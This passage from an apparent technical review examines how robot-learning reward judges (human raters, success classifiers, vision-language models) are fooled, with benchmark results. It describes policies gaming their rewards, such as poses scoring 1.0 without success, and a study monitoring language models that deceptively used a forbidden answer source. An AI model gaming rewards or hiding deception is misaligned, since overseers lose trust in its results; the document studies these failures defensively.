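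The hard part is finding out what evaluators believe. If the engineer in the grasping example assumes a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same calculation gives hovering a value of 0.5. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate people's beliefs, but they don't test this. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulated cases about installing software, where the beliefs were known exactly. The correction found the best policy in three cases, while the standard method found it in none.

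*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) restates the earlier theorem as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the truly best policy, by at least the difference in their true performance. In the grasping example, a trusting evaluator overrates hovering by 0.95 and grasping by 0, and this gap exceeds the true difference of 0.60.

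Li and colleagues then add a monitor, a second model that sees the whole attempt and is trained to expose deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the policy loses reward when the verifier confirms a claim. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the resulting equilibrium is honest if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deception. The guarantee can also hold with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalty remains sufficient.

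The experiments tested the method only on language models. In a question-answering task with a forbidden source of answers, models trained against a fixed monitor used the source in 37% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With the trained monitor, the rate was 0.0% for all three models.

It is less clear how much this would help with grasping. In a simulator, the full record of an attempt includes the object's position, so a rule can often check the grasp directly. On a real robot, the monitor would need information that the evaluator hadn't used, such as finger readings or the rest of the video. If it had only the same ambiguous clip, training wouldn't let it recover the missing distance.

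### A vision-language model as the judge

A 2025 student project at Stanford found a similar failure when a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, replaced the human judge. In the task, FetchReach, a simulated Fetch arm moves its gripper to a red target without grasping anything, so the project is evidence about judging distance, not faked grasps.

The judge, Gemma-3 27B, received an image of the scene and produced a numerical reward. Before training a policy, the students moved the gripper around and compared the model's scores with the gripper's actual distance to the target. When the gripper and target were equally far from the camera, the scores correlated with closeness at 0.6. When they were on the same line of sight, the correlation was −0.2, so the scores did not help in judging the remaining distance.

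The students then trained a policy on these scores and tested it with 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper ended within 5 cm of the target in only 7% of attempts. The students had solved the task with its ordinary reward, so the poor result didn't simply mean that the arm couldn't learn to reach.

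Their fix was to use a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half, which is simpler than the randomized camera position they describe. The clustering along the line of sight disappeared, and success rose from 7% to 41%. In 95% of attempts, the gripper ended within 12 cm of the target.

This worked even though the model still judged one image at a time. A gripper 30 cm in front of the target may look right from the front, but it looks wrong from the side. If the model judges half the attempts from each view, that position earns a high score only about half the time, while the target, the only point where the two lines of sight cross, earns one from both views.

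The fix would be weaker if the policy could detect which camera was used for scoring, because it could then learn a different trick for each view. The fix removed one systematic error, but the scores were still imprecise, and 59% of attempts remained outside the 5 cm limit. Long training times also limited how many runs the students could do.

A success classifier trained on goal images from one camera can have the same weakness, because the view itself doesn't show the distance. General vision-language models also make other errors that changing the camera wouldn't fix.

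### What each remedy leaves open

Better depth information can reveal that a hand is far in front of the object, but not how firmly the fingers are pressing. A hand that only touches the object may still pass as a grasp until the robot tries to lift the object.

Depth cues such as OpenAI's white lines are easy to add and need no extra camera. They work only if the judge uses them correctly, and small gaps may still be hard to see. With a real robot, a grid on the table could serve a similar purpose, but it would show the hand's distance less clearly once the hand was in the air.

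A second view gives more direct evidence, but its placement matters. With the camera 20 cm to the side in the earlier example, a hand 30 cm in front of the object appears 51 pixels away from it, while a hand 1 cm in front appears only 1.2 pixels away. A camera 1 m directly to the side of the object would show the same 1 cm gap as 6 pixels. That is still small, and the fingers may hide the contact from both cameras.

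*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) gives some evidence of how much a side view can help, although it tested policies rather than judges. The robots had to follow a surgeon's thread using a side camera and a camera on the arm. Without the side camera, they made depth errors in 40% to 65% of attempts, depending on the policy. Without the arm camera, they made sideways errors in 30% to 45%.

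A wrist camera moves with the hand, so the robot can't block its view by placing the arm in front of it. But if the camera looks down between the fingers, an object 10 cm below the fingertips can appear to be between them. An object can also cover the lens. *Pixel* (2026), which describes a mobile robot with cameras on its head and wrists, reports that a jacket could block both wrist cameras during a handover while the head camera still had a clear view.

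A depth sensor measures distance directly, so it would easily distinguish a hand at 0.7 m from an object at 1.0 m. It can't measure an object that is completely hidden behind the hand, so the judge must rely on the object's last known position or use another view. Depth images also have holes where the sensor returns no reading.

These holes may matter more than small measurement errors. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) found that complete depth images raised the success of simulated policies by about 10 percentage points. Most of that gain remained even with 20 times the noise of a real camera, but it was no longer detectable when holes covered about a sixth of the wrist image. Filling the holes and marking them as valid restored most of the gain. But the filled values are estimates, and they could mislead a judge if they are wrong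 where the fingers meet the object.

Combining two depth cameras can introduce its own errors. In a sorting task in *OCRA* (2026), parts of small objects were missing from the depth images, and calibration errors misaligned the two views. The robot succeeded in only 50% of attempts with this depth data.

Random viewpoints make it harder for a policy to exploit one line of sight, but the judge has to work from every viewpoint used. Moving only the judge's camera avoids the separate problem of making the policy work from new viewpoints. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated policies with external cameras in new positions, and average success was 37.4% without its training method and 78.4% with it.

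Researchers can also let the judge answer "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues gave people this option and left the comparisons they couldn't judge out of the training data. This avoids recording a guess as a preference, but the reward model still scores the unclear attempts. Without feedback on those attempts, the scores could be too high, as happened in Pong when people stopped giving feedback.

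A stricter rule would count an unclear grasp as a failure. The instructions for one of the paper's pendulum tasks similarly ranked a visibly upright pendulum above one that was out of view. In the worked example, the stricter rule would score both grasping and hovering 0, so the policy that grasps the object and shows it to the camera would win. But the rule would also reject real grasps that the hand hides. It also works only if people realize that the view is unclear, and the evaluators in the 2017 case apparently thought they had seen a grasp.

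## Training a success classifier from example images

A robot can take tens of thousands of camera images while learning one task, far more than a person could label. Many researchers therefore have a person label a small set, then train a neural network, called a success classifier, to judge the rest. Such a classifier usually covers one task and one camera arrangement, unlike reward models intended for many tasks.

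### From images to a reward

The classifier takes an image $s$ and outputs $p(s)$, its estimate of the probability that the image shows a success. Each training image has a label $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training reduces the average of

$$-y\log p(s) - (1-y)\log\big(1-p(s)\big).$$

For a success image, this loss is 0.01 if the network outputs 0.99 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01.

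Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used the logarithm of the probability as the reward at every step:

$$r(s) = \log p(s)$$

This reward is never above zero, so the robot does best by quickly reaching an image that scores close to 1 and staying there. The logarithm also helps early in training, because an image that scores 0.01 gives a reward 2.3 higher than one that scores 0.001, even though both look like clear failures.

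That guidance disappears if the network's output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 with a small change in the image. To smooth the output, Singh and colleagues used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image is labeled 0.7. In simulation, mixup greatly improved results on opening a door and lifting a ball but made pushing slightly worse.

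### A score of 1.0 with the object off its target

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a post about this research, shows a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier output a success probability of 1.0, but the object wasn't on the marker. The policy had learned to move the arm "in a peculiar way" that was missing from the failure images. The post shows one example and gives no figure for how often this happened.

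Training controls the classifier's output only on images similar to its training images. On other images, the classifier may mistake failure for success or the reverse. An arm moving at random might never reach a pose that wrongly scores 1.0, but reinforcement learning searches for high scores and can find one. A plain classifier avoids this only if its failure images cover everything the robot might do.

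The same problem can arise in grasping, where it may be worse than in pushing because the hand tends to be closed and raised in every success image. If most failure images show the hand open or near the table, the network can separate the two groups from the hand alone. It may then give a high score to a closed, empty hand at the right height.

Direct evidence from grasping is weaker. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table. With a plain classifier as the reward, most of the five training runs failed. But most runs also failed when the reward came from the simulator's yes-or-no record of success, so the ball may have been too hard for the policy to pick up.

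### Using the policy's own attempts as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method that needs no failure images from the user. The program runs the policy and labels every state the policy reaches as a failure. It trains the classifier to distinguish these states from the user's success examples, trains the policy on the new scores, and repeats. If the policy finds an odd arm pose that scores 1.0, that pose becomes a failure example in the next round and its score falls.

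The classifier has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is the learned score and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log D\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\log(1-D)\big].$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. The first term rewards states that resemble the examples, and the second rewards varied actions.

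Once the policy starts to succeed, VICE labels those successes as failures too. Suppose each round of training uses 100 of the user's success images and 100 images from the policy, and the policy's successes look just like the user's. Ignoring the action term, the best possible classifier then gives each kind of image a score equal to the fraction of images of that kind that came from the user.

| Successes among the policy's 100 images | Score for a success | Score for a failure |
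|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100/110 = 0.91 | 0 |
| 50 | 100/150 = 0.67 | 0 |
| 100 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 0 (no longer occurs) |

The wrong labels lower the score for successes, but failures still score lower than successes because none of the user's images look like failures, so the reward still favors success. However, the classifier no longer measures success well. With a threshold of 0.9, it would classify every attempt by a perfect policy as a failure.

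The calculation also assumes that the user's examples include every kind of success. If they all show a mug held by its rim, a good grasp by the handle appears only among the failures, so training discourages it. This is partly why VICE needs many examples. Fu and colleagues used 10,000 for a simulated pushing task judged from images.

On that task, VICE left the object about a third as far from its target as a classifier whose failure images came from random movements. It also did better than training on the simulator's true yes-or-no record of success, leaving the object about half as far away. Fu and colleagues attribute this to VICE's smoother reward, which rises as the object approaches its target.

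The classifier can also become too accurate to be useful. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which used VICE on image-based tasks, notes that telling a clumsy early attempt from a goal image is much easier than learning to reach the goal. Early attempts can then all score close to zero, so the scores don't show the policy how to improve. To counter this, the paper used mixup, random image cropping, and a limit on how sharply the network's output can change.

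### Asking about the highest-scoring images

Singh and colleagues also tried asking a person for a few labels during training. At fixed intervals, the program selects one image from those collected since the last question:

$$k = \arg\max_t\, \log p(s_t)$$

The person says whether image $k$ shows a success, and the program retrains the classifier with the answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ).

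Training pushes a policy toward high scores, so the errors it exploits are failures that score close to 1. Asking about high-scoring images targets these errors. It also wastes fewer questions on obvious failures, which make up most of what a robot sees early in training. A more common approach is to ask about the images with probabilities near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. That makes sense if the aim is to classify every image correctly, but the strange arm movement that scored 1.0 would have been one of the last images chosen. Singh and colleagues report that this approach worked poorly in practice, but they give no figures.

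One weakness of this rule is that the person rarely gets to label real successes that the classifier scores low. The rule also depends on the person judging the image correctly, and someone fooled by a hovering hand would add a false success to the training data.

The combined method, VICE-RAQ, learns only from "yes" answers, because VICE already labels everything the policy does as a failure. Each "yes" adds a new success example, which could be the missing picture of a mug held by its handle.

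### Results on a real robot

The researchers tested four versions on a Sawyer arm that received only camera images. Each task started with 80 success images, and each success rate comes from 10 trials.

| Task | Questions | Training time | Plain classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
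| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The plain classifier failed completely, and only the combined method solved all three tasks. Ten trials is a small test, since a policy with a true success rate of 75% would pass all ten about 6% of the time. The scores of zero also don't show how many of the failed policies had learned to fool the classifier.

None of the tasks required the robot to grasp anything, because it started with the cloth or book already in its gripper. However, in the cloth task, a policy trained with a reward based on hand position moved the hand straight to the correct place without draping the cloth over the box.

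Later researchers used VICE in larger real-robot systems, including the one in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020). But some of the most successful recent systems use a plain classifier again.

### Why plain classifiers came back

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. An operator guides the robot through a task about ten times and presses a button when it succeeds. This typically produces 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in about five minutes. The researchers train the classifier on these images, sometimes adding others that it gets wrong, before reinforcement learning begins.

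The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task. In one task, the robot had to grasp a loose USB connector, plug it in and let go. The classifier for this task used one side camera and was 96% accurate. After 2.5 hours of training, the policy had a 100% success rate.

The researchers ran four of the policies in sequence to install a memory card, a drive and a USB cable on a motherboard, and the computer then started. This is good evidence that the policies weren't just fooling their classifiers. The USB classifier also checked for insertion, which is harder to fake than a lift because the robot can't plug in a connector it never picked up.

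HIL-SERL probably succeeds with a plain classifier because its policy encounters fewer unfamiliar situations. A person takes control when the robot gets into trouble, and half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections. The researchers did not test which of these measures, if any, keeps the policy from exploiting the classifier. A team that removes the human supervisor may therefore need VICE or active queries.

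The choice of failure images matters too. For tasks such as inserting a memory card, *PAKT* (2026) used about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images per task. The failures deliberately included near misses, such as a card only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. For grasping, a similar set should include:

- an empty hand closed at the height of a successful lift
- a hand directly between the camera and the object
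- an object resting against the fingers or pinched by its edge
- a neighboring object in the hand

A frozen classifier can fail when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot that pushed candy, and changed the scene twice during training. By the end, the frozen classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) had fallen to about 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that they kept updating finished at about 96%.

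These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because the test images came from the same growing collection as the training data, which favors the updated classifier. The figures also come from a single run and measure agreement with an operator's button presses, not with independently checked outcomes.

EvoHIL treats an image as a success example only if the operator confirms it. It labels every other image a failure, even if the classifier rewarded it, so that a false success can't become evidence for itself. The cost is that a real success counts as a failure whenever the operator forgets to press the button. The probability that the classifier learns is

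$$P(\text{confirmed}) = q \times P(\text{success}),$$

where $q$ is the chance that the operator confirms a success. If $q$ is always 0.8, every score is too low but the ranking stays correct. If the operator confirms 90% of ordinary grasps but only 30% of unusual ones, an unusual grasp that always works scores 0.3, less than an ordinary one that works half the time (0.45).

### Choosing a threshold

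VICE uses the classifier's score directly as the reward, but most of these newer systems turn the classifier's probability into a yes-or-no reward. The version of HIL-SERL in Hugging Face's LeRobot library has a default threshold of 0.5. EvoHIL requires a probability above 0.95 in two consecutive images.

The right threshold depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of real grasps and 4% of failures at a threshold of 0.5, and 80% of real grasps and 0.4% of failures at 0.95. A new policy makes 1,000 attempts, and 50 are real grasps.

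| Threshold | Real grasps accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 38 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 3.8 | 9% |

The higher threshold rejects a few real grasps along with nine tenths of the false ones. This is usually a good tradeoff early in training, unless the real grasps it rejects are all of one useful kind.

The table treats each attempt as a single decision, but a robot that checks ten images a second makes 120 decisions in 12 seconds. If each failure image had an independent 1% chance of passing, about 70% of failed attempts would pass at some point. Requiring two consecutive images to pass would reduce this to about 1%. But neighboring images are nearly identical, so errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. The rule removes single-image errors, but a policy that has found a misleading pose can hold it for another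 tenth of a second.

No threshold can reject a failed grasp that the classifier scores at 1.0. Correcting that error requires retraining the classifier on new images of failures, so collecting its mistakes matters more than adjusting the threshold.

A single accuracy figure is also a poor basis for setting a threshold. With five failure images for every success, a classifier that labels every image a failure is 83% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance but can still hide a high rate of accepted failures. EvoHIL puts an updated classifier into use only if its balanced accuracy exceeds 92%, and a classifier that recognizes 99% of successes but accepts 14% of failures would pass. A classifier used as a training reward should have a separate limit on the share of failures it accepts.

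Measuring that share takes many separate attempts. If a classifier rejects all 300 of 300 independent failures, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of similar failures. A thousand images from ten attempts give much weaker evidence, because most are near copies of each other. The result also may not hold for behavior the policy learns later, so engineers need to recheck the error rate as training proceeds.

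### Classifiers that score evaluations

A classifier used only to test finished policies faces less optimization pressure. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that run such tests day and night. A person collects about 1,000 images for each scene, and the researchers use them to fine-tune PaliGemma, a vision-language model, to answer a question such as whether a toy eggplant is in the sink or the basket. If the model's accuracy is 95% or lower, they collect images it gets wrong and retrain it. They also keep the lighting constant, which avoids some of the changes that made the frozen classifier in EvoHIL fail.

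They measured accuracy on roughly 100 images. A score of 96 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90% to 98%, so a classifier can pass the test without meeting the 95% standard.

The stations tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials for each combination. They counted 408 successes in 1,500 trials, while people running separate trials counted 379. The automatic count was higher in 10 of the 30 combinations, lower in 2 and equal in 18. The largest gap was in folding a cloth, where the stations counted 12 successes out of 50 for one policy and people counted 3 out of 50. Because the trials were separate, some of these differences may be due to chance. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94, which is high enough to rank policies whose success rates are far apart.

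On the two pick-and-place tasks, the automatic and human totals matched exactly for every policy, but that doesn't prove every verdict was right. In a run of 50 attempts to put the eggplant in the sink, Zhou and colleagues found three false successes caused by failures to reset the scene. Most likely, the eggplant was still in the sink from an earlier trial, so the final image showed a success the policy hadn't produced. Requiring the image from the start of each trial to show a failure would fix this, whereas a more accurate classifier would still accept the final image.

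## Using a general vision-language model as the judge

A team that trains a success classifier for one task has to collect new images for the next. HIL-SERL typically needed about 1,200 labeled images for each task's classifier. A general vision-language model may need only a sentence describing the task, because it takes the instruction as part of its input. The same model can therefore judge whether a robot picked up a mug or put a lid on a pot. Avoiding new data collection matters more now that a single policy can attempt many tasks.

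### From video to score

The judge receives several frames from the attempt, the instruction and usually a description of the grading scale. An image encoder converts the frames into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. Some judges then write a grade, such as 4 out of 5. Others convert the model's raw scores for the answers "success" and "failure" into a probability of success, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips.

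*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) uses a two-answer readout of this kind on 10 frames. A probability lets the team choose its own threshold. Whatever the output, the judge can only use what the frames show. Five frames spread evenly over a ten-second attempt are 2.5 seconds apart, which is long enough for a robot to drop an object unseen.

A general vision-language model can judge whether a grasp succeeded without further training. Specialized reward models are vision-language models that have been trained further on robot videos.

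### Making failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two specialized models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, starting from the open model Qwen3-VL. Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Nearly all of these demonstrations are successes, but training a judge also requires examples of failure.

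The researchers created failures in two ways. They kept a video but changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting it on a shelf, or a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop before finishing. A vision-language model then discarded examples whose grade didn't fit the video. The researchers also added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people had graded the natural successes and failures of real policies, for a total of 45,072 training examples.

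RoboReward grades the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). A 3 means good progress with a major requirement violated, and a 4 means that one minor requirement is missing. Lee and colleagues chose a graded scale because, when a trained model supplied the reward, policies in simulation learned much better from progress scores than from yes-or-no verdicts.

The relabeled videos show a competent robot doing a different task from the one in the label, and the shortened videos end before the robot finishes, so neither kind shows a fumbled grasp. When the researchers left out both kinds of created failure, the 4B model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels, but its error on the RoboArena videos stayed at about 0.8. The created failures therefore helped mainly on test videos whose failures were created the same way.

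The benchmark has 2,831 examples, each checked by a person. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 levels, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically to reason about robots, came eleventh at 0.91. An average error can hide the mistakes that matter most in training. A judge that is off by one level on 68 of 100 attempts has an average error of 0.68, and so does a judge that grades 83 attempts correctly and gives the other 17, all complete failures, a score of 5.

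Lee and colleagues also used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two unfamiliar tasks, and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The monkey task had 10 successes with RoboReward, 15 with a person and 2 with Gemini. The gap between RoboReward and the person could be chance, but RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is clearer.

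Three videos show how Gemini went wrong. In one, the robot held the monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down, and Gemini gave the full score of 5. In another, the gripper ended up beside the drawer's handle with the drawer still shut, and Gemini again gave a 5. In the third, the drawer opened, but Gemini gave a 2. When the researchers asked for a description of the shut drawer, Gemini wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and dragged the box. Lee and colleagues suggest that it relied on partial evidence and assumed the task had gone as such tasks usually do. For grasping, the error with the shut drawer is the most worrying of the three, because Gemini reported a grasp that the video did not clearly show.

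### Training on comparisons

It is hard to say how much progress a robot has made if it lifts a cup and then drops it, but much easier to say that another attempt went better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on comparisons. The model receives an instruction and two videos, and learns to predict which video shows the task done better, much as the 2017 reward model learned to predict which clip a person would prefer.

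A failed attempt can then be paired with a better one instead of being graded. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and only one video matches the instruction. The rest are each made from a single demonstration, with part of one copy played in reverse so that the robot seems to undo its work. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length to choose between them.

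Robometer also learns to estimate progress. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the middle frame counts as about half done whether or not the robot has grasped anything by then. A video of the wrong task gets a target of zero at every frame.

The training data, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. On recordings from new scenes, the researchers used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. If there are no ties, 82% and 75% of pairs are in the right order, respectively. When trained only on progress, Robometer scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding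 failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

In online training on a real arm, Robometer raised success at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, while RoboReward 4B reached 55%. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward 4B reached 20%, the same as the starting policy. These figures, each again from 20 trials, come from the developers of one of the two models.

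Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the difference on the bowl task to false successes. RoboReward frequently gave the top score of 5 to unrelated behavior, such as picking up the wrong object. In this setup, the score also determined when an attempt ended. A false 5 therefore reinforced the wrong behavior by rewarding the wrong grasp and ending the attempt before the robot could put the object back and try again.

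RoboReward's scale may contribute to this even when the model applies it correctly. The guidelines for checking its training labels give the wrong object as an example of an error that deserves a 3, while a robot that misses everything gets a 1. A policy that can't yet find the right object would then score higher by grasping any object than by grasping nothing. Robometer avoids this in principle by setting a target of zero for the wrong task, but training against it also increased wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues.

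### High reward with no successes

Untuned models can fail more completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to give a yes-or-no verdict on five frames. For one simulated task, picking up a nut and placing it on a peg, they trained a policy with the model's verdict as the reward at every step. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task in any of five runs.

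The judge often marked the task as successful too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut. On clips from demonstrations of this task, it accepted 5.3% of those in which the nut was not yet on the peg and only 0.6% of those in which it was. An unfinished clip was thus about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one, so a policy would probably have lost reward by placing the nut, even though the judge's false-positive rate looks low.

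Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged. It starts with a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation. The program cuts each one off at every possible frame and labels each clip by whether the task is complete at that point. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction and examples of the judge's mistakes, then proposes new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

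$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}.$$

This formula puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false successes. A judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, and a perfect judge scores only 1.01. The search can get stuck on an instruction that never gives a reward, so the program runs it ten times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

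| Simulated task | False successes, before → after | Real successes accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The new instruction for the can requires the gripper to have let go and stopped moving, which rules out a reward during the lift. But the zeros come from the same clips that the program used to choose the wording. Those clips all come from competent demonstrations, so they include unfinished attempts but few, if any, clumsy ones.

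The better test of the new rewards is how well policies trained on them perform. Success improved on both the can and square nut tasks, and by up to 40% on a second set of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about equal to training on the hand-written success rule. However, that rule checked only whether the gripper was within a few centimeters of a target position, and the robot started with the lid already in its gripper, so a lid held just above the pot could pass.

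Some of the new instructions are also wrong. One describes a blue stick as red, and another requires a closed box to be lifted off the table, although the task was only to close it. Such wording may fit the model's errors on a few demonstrations without defining the task. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it could overfit if the visual conditions change.

### Errors that matter for grasping

These models are worst at judging contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy. Models were close to perfect when the outcome depended on whether an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact.

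When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success. More reasoning did not fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the part that determined the outcome improved the best model by about two percentage points. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability and may miss a weak grasp until something visibly moves.

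The camera's view also affects whether a judge can tell a held object from a nearby one, as the arm that stopped along the camera's line of sight showed. An obscured view can also make a judge reject a successful grasp. *Contact Harness* (2026) describes a robot that grasped and lifted a bowl, and whose program then looked for the bowl in the camera image to confirm the grasp. The gripper hid the bowl, and the program often mistook a plate on the table for it. The program concluded that the grasp had failed, opened the gripper to try again and dropped the bowl.

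Published detection rates for missed grasps can look much better than this. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its failure detector caught 89% of imprecise grasps or pushes and 86% of cases where the gripper did not close. It caught 85% of attempts on the wrong object, but only 61% of those that left the right object in the wrong place or state. On FailBench, which draws on a wider range of sources, the same detector had a balanced accuracy of 63%. RoboReward 8B, the leader on its own benchmark, scored 62%, below every general-purpose model in the test except the smallest.

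Choosing the wrong object or destination is hard to detect for a different reason. The grasp, lift and release can all look perfect, so the judge has to check them against the instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November on RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose models reported setbacks far more often when an object was dropped than they did overall, but only slightly more often when it was placed in the wrong spot. Robometer was among the specialized models that responded most clearly to wrong placements, but every specialized model missed at least half of them.

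A judge must also distinguish a finished task from a nearly finished one, as the example of the monkey and the nut shows. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used RoboReward to train a real arm on tasks that included picking up an apple and stacking a cube. The model had the same trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes, and the policy's success rate did not improve reliably. Grasp rewards are especially prone to this error because the scene looks much the same just before the fingers close as just after.

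None of the 27 judges and reward models in the November test could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When no view showed the task at all, most of those that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

### Scores on recordings and results in training

RRM-Bench-1K includes newer models than FailBench, which had none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 families. The table shows some of the RRM-Bench-1K results with a single camera. The general-purpose models judged a whole sequence of frames. A setback is a moment when the robot loses progress, for example by dropping an object.

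| Judge | Ranking of final results ($\tau$) | Correlation with elapsed time | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.47 | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| SOLE-R1 8B | 0.20 | 0.68 | 49% | 15% |
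| A clock | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | none reported |

The second column shows a common measure of reward models, which is how steadily their scores rise during a successful video. A model that output only the elapsed time, without using the video's content, would get a perfect result. A high value is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice an object falling out of the hand.

The best judges are already useful for sorting recordings. The top tenth of attempts selected by Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol contained about twice the usual share of fully completed tasks. One model can judge many robots and tasks, and several specialized models are small enough to run locally. However, further training on robot videos doesn't always extend the range of robots and tasks a model can judge. RoboJev, released in October, had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from a familiar type of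 robot. On recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, it had an 89% chance of scoring a random success higher than a random failure, compared with 90% for the model it started from.

It is less clear that a model that scores better on recordings also gives a better training reward. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. But they tested only three simulated tasks, using one base model and versions of it from different stages of training. Comparing different models can give a different result.

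In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, with a judge's score as the only reward. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the policies quickly found behavior that earned high scores without completing the task. Policies trained with SOLE-R1, which writes out its reasoning about what has changed before giving each score, succeeded on 24 tasks, while those trained with the other judges succeeded on fewer than 10. Yet in the November test, SOLE-R1 ranked finished attempts far less well than Robometer, one of the models it had beaten in training. The tasks differed, and Schroeder and colleagues were testing their own model, so this doesn't prove that SOLE-R1 is the better reward, but it does show why a team can't choose a training reward from a ranking of fixed recordings alone.

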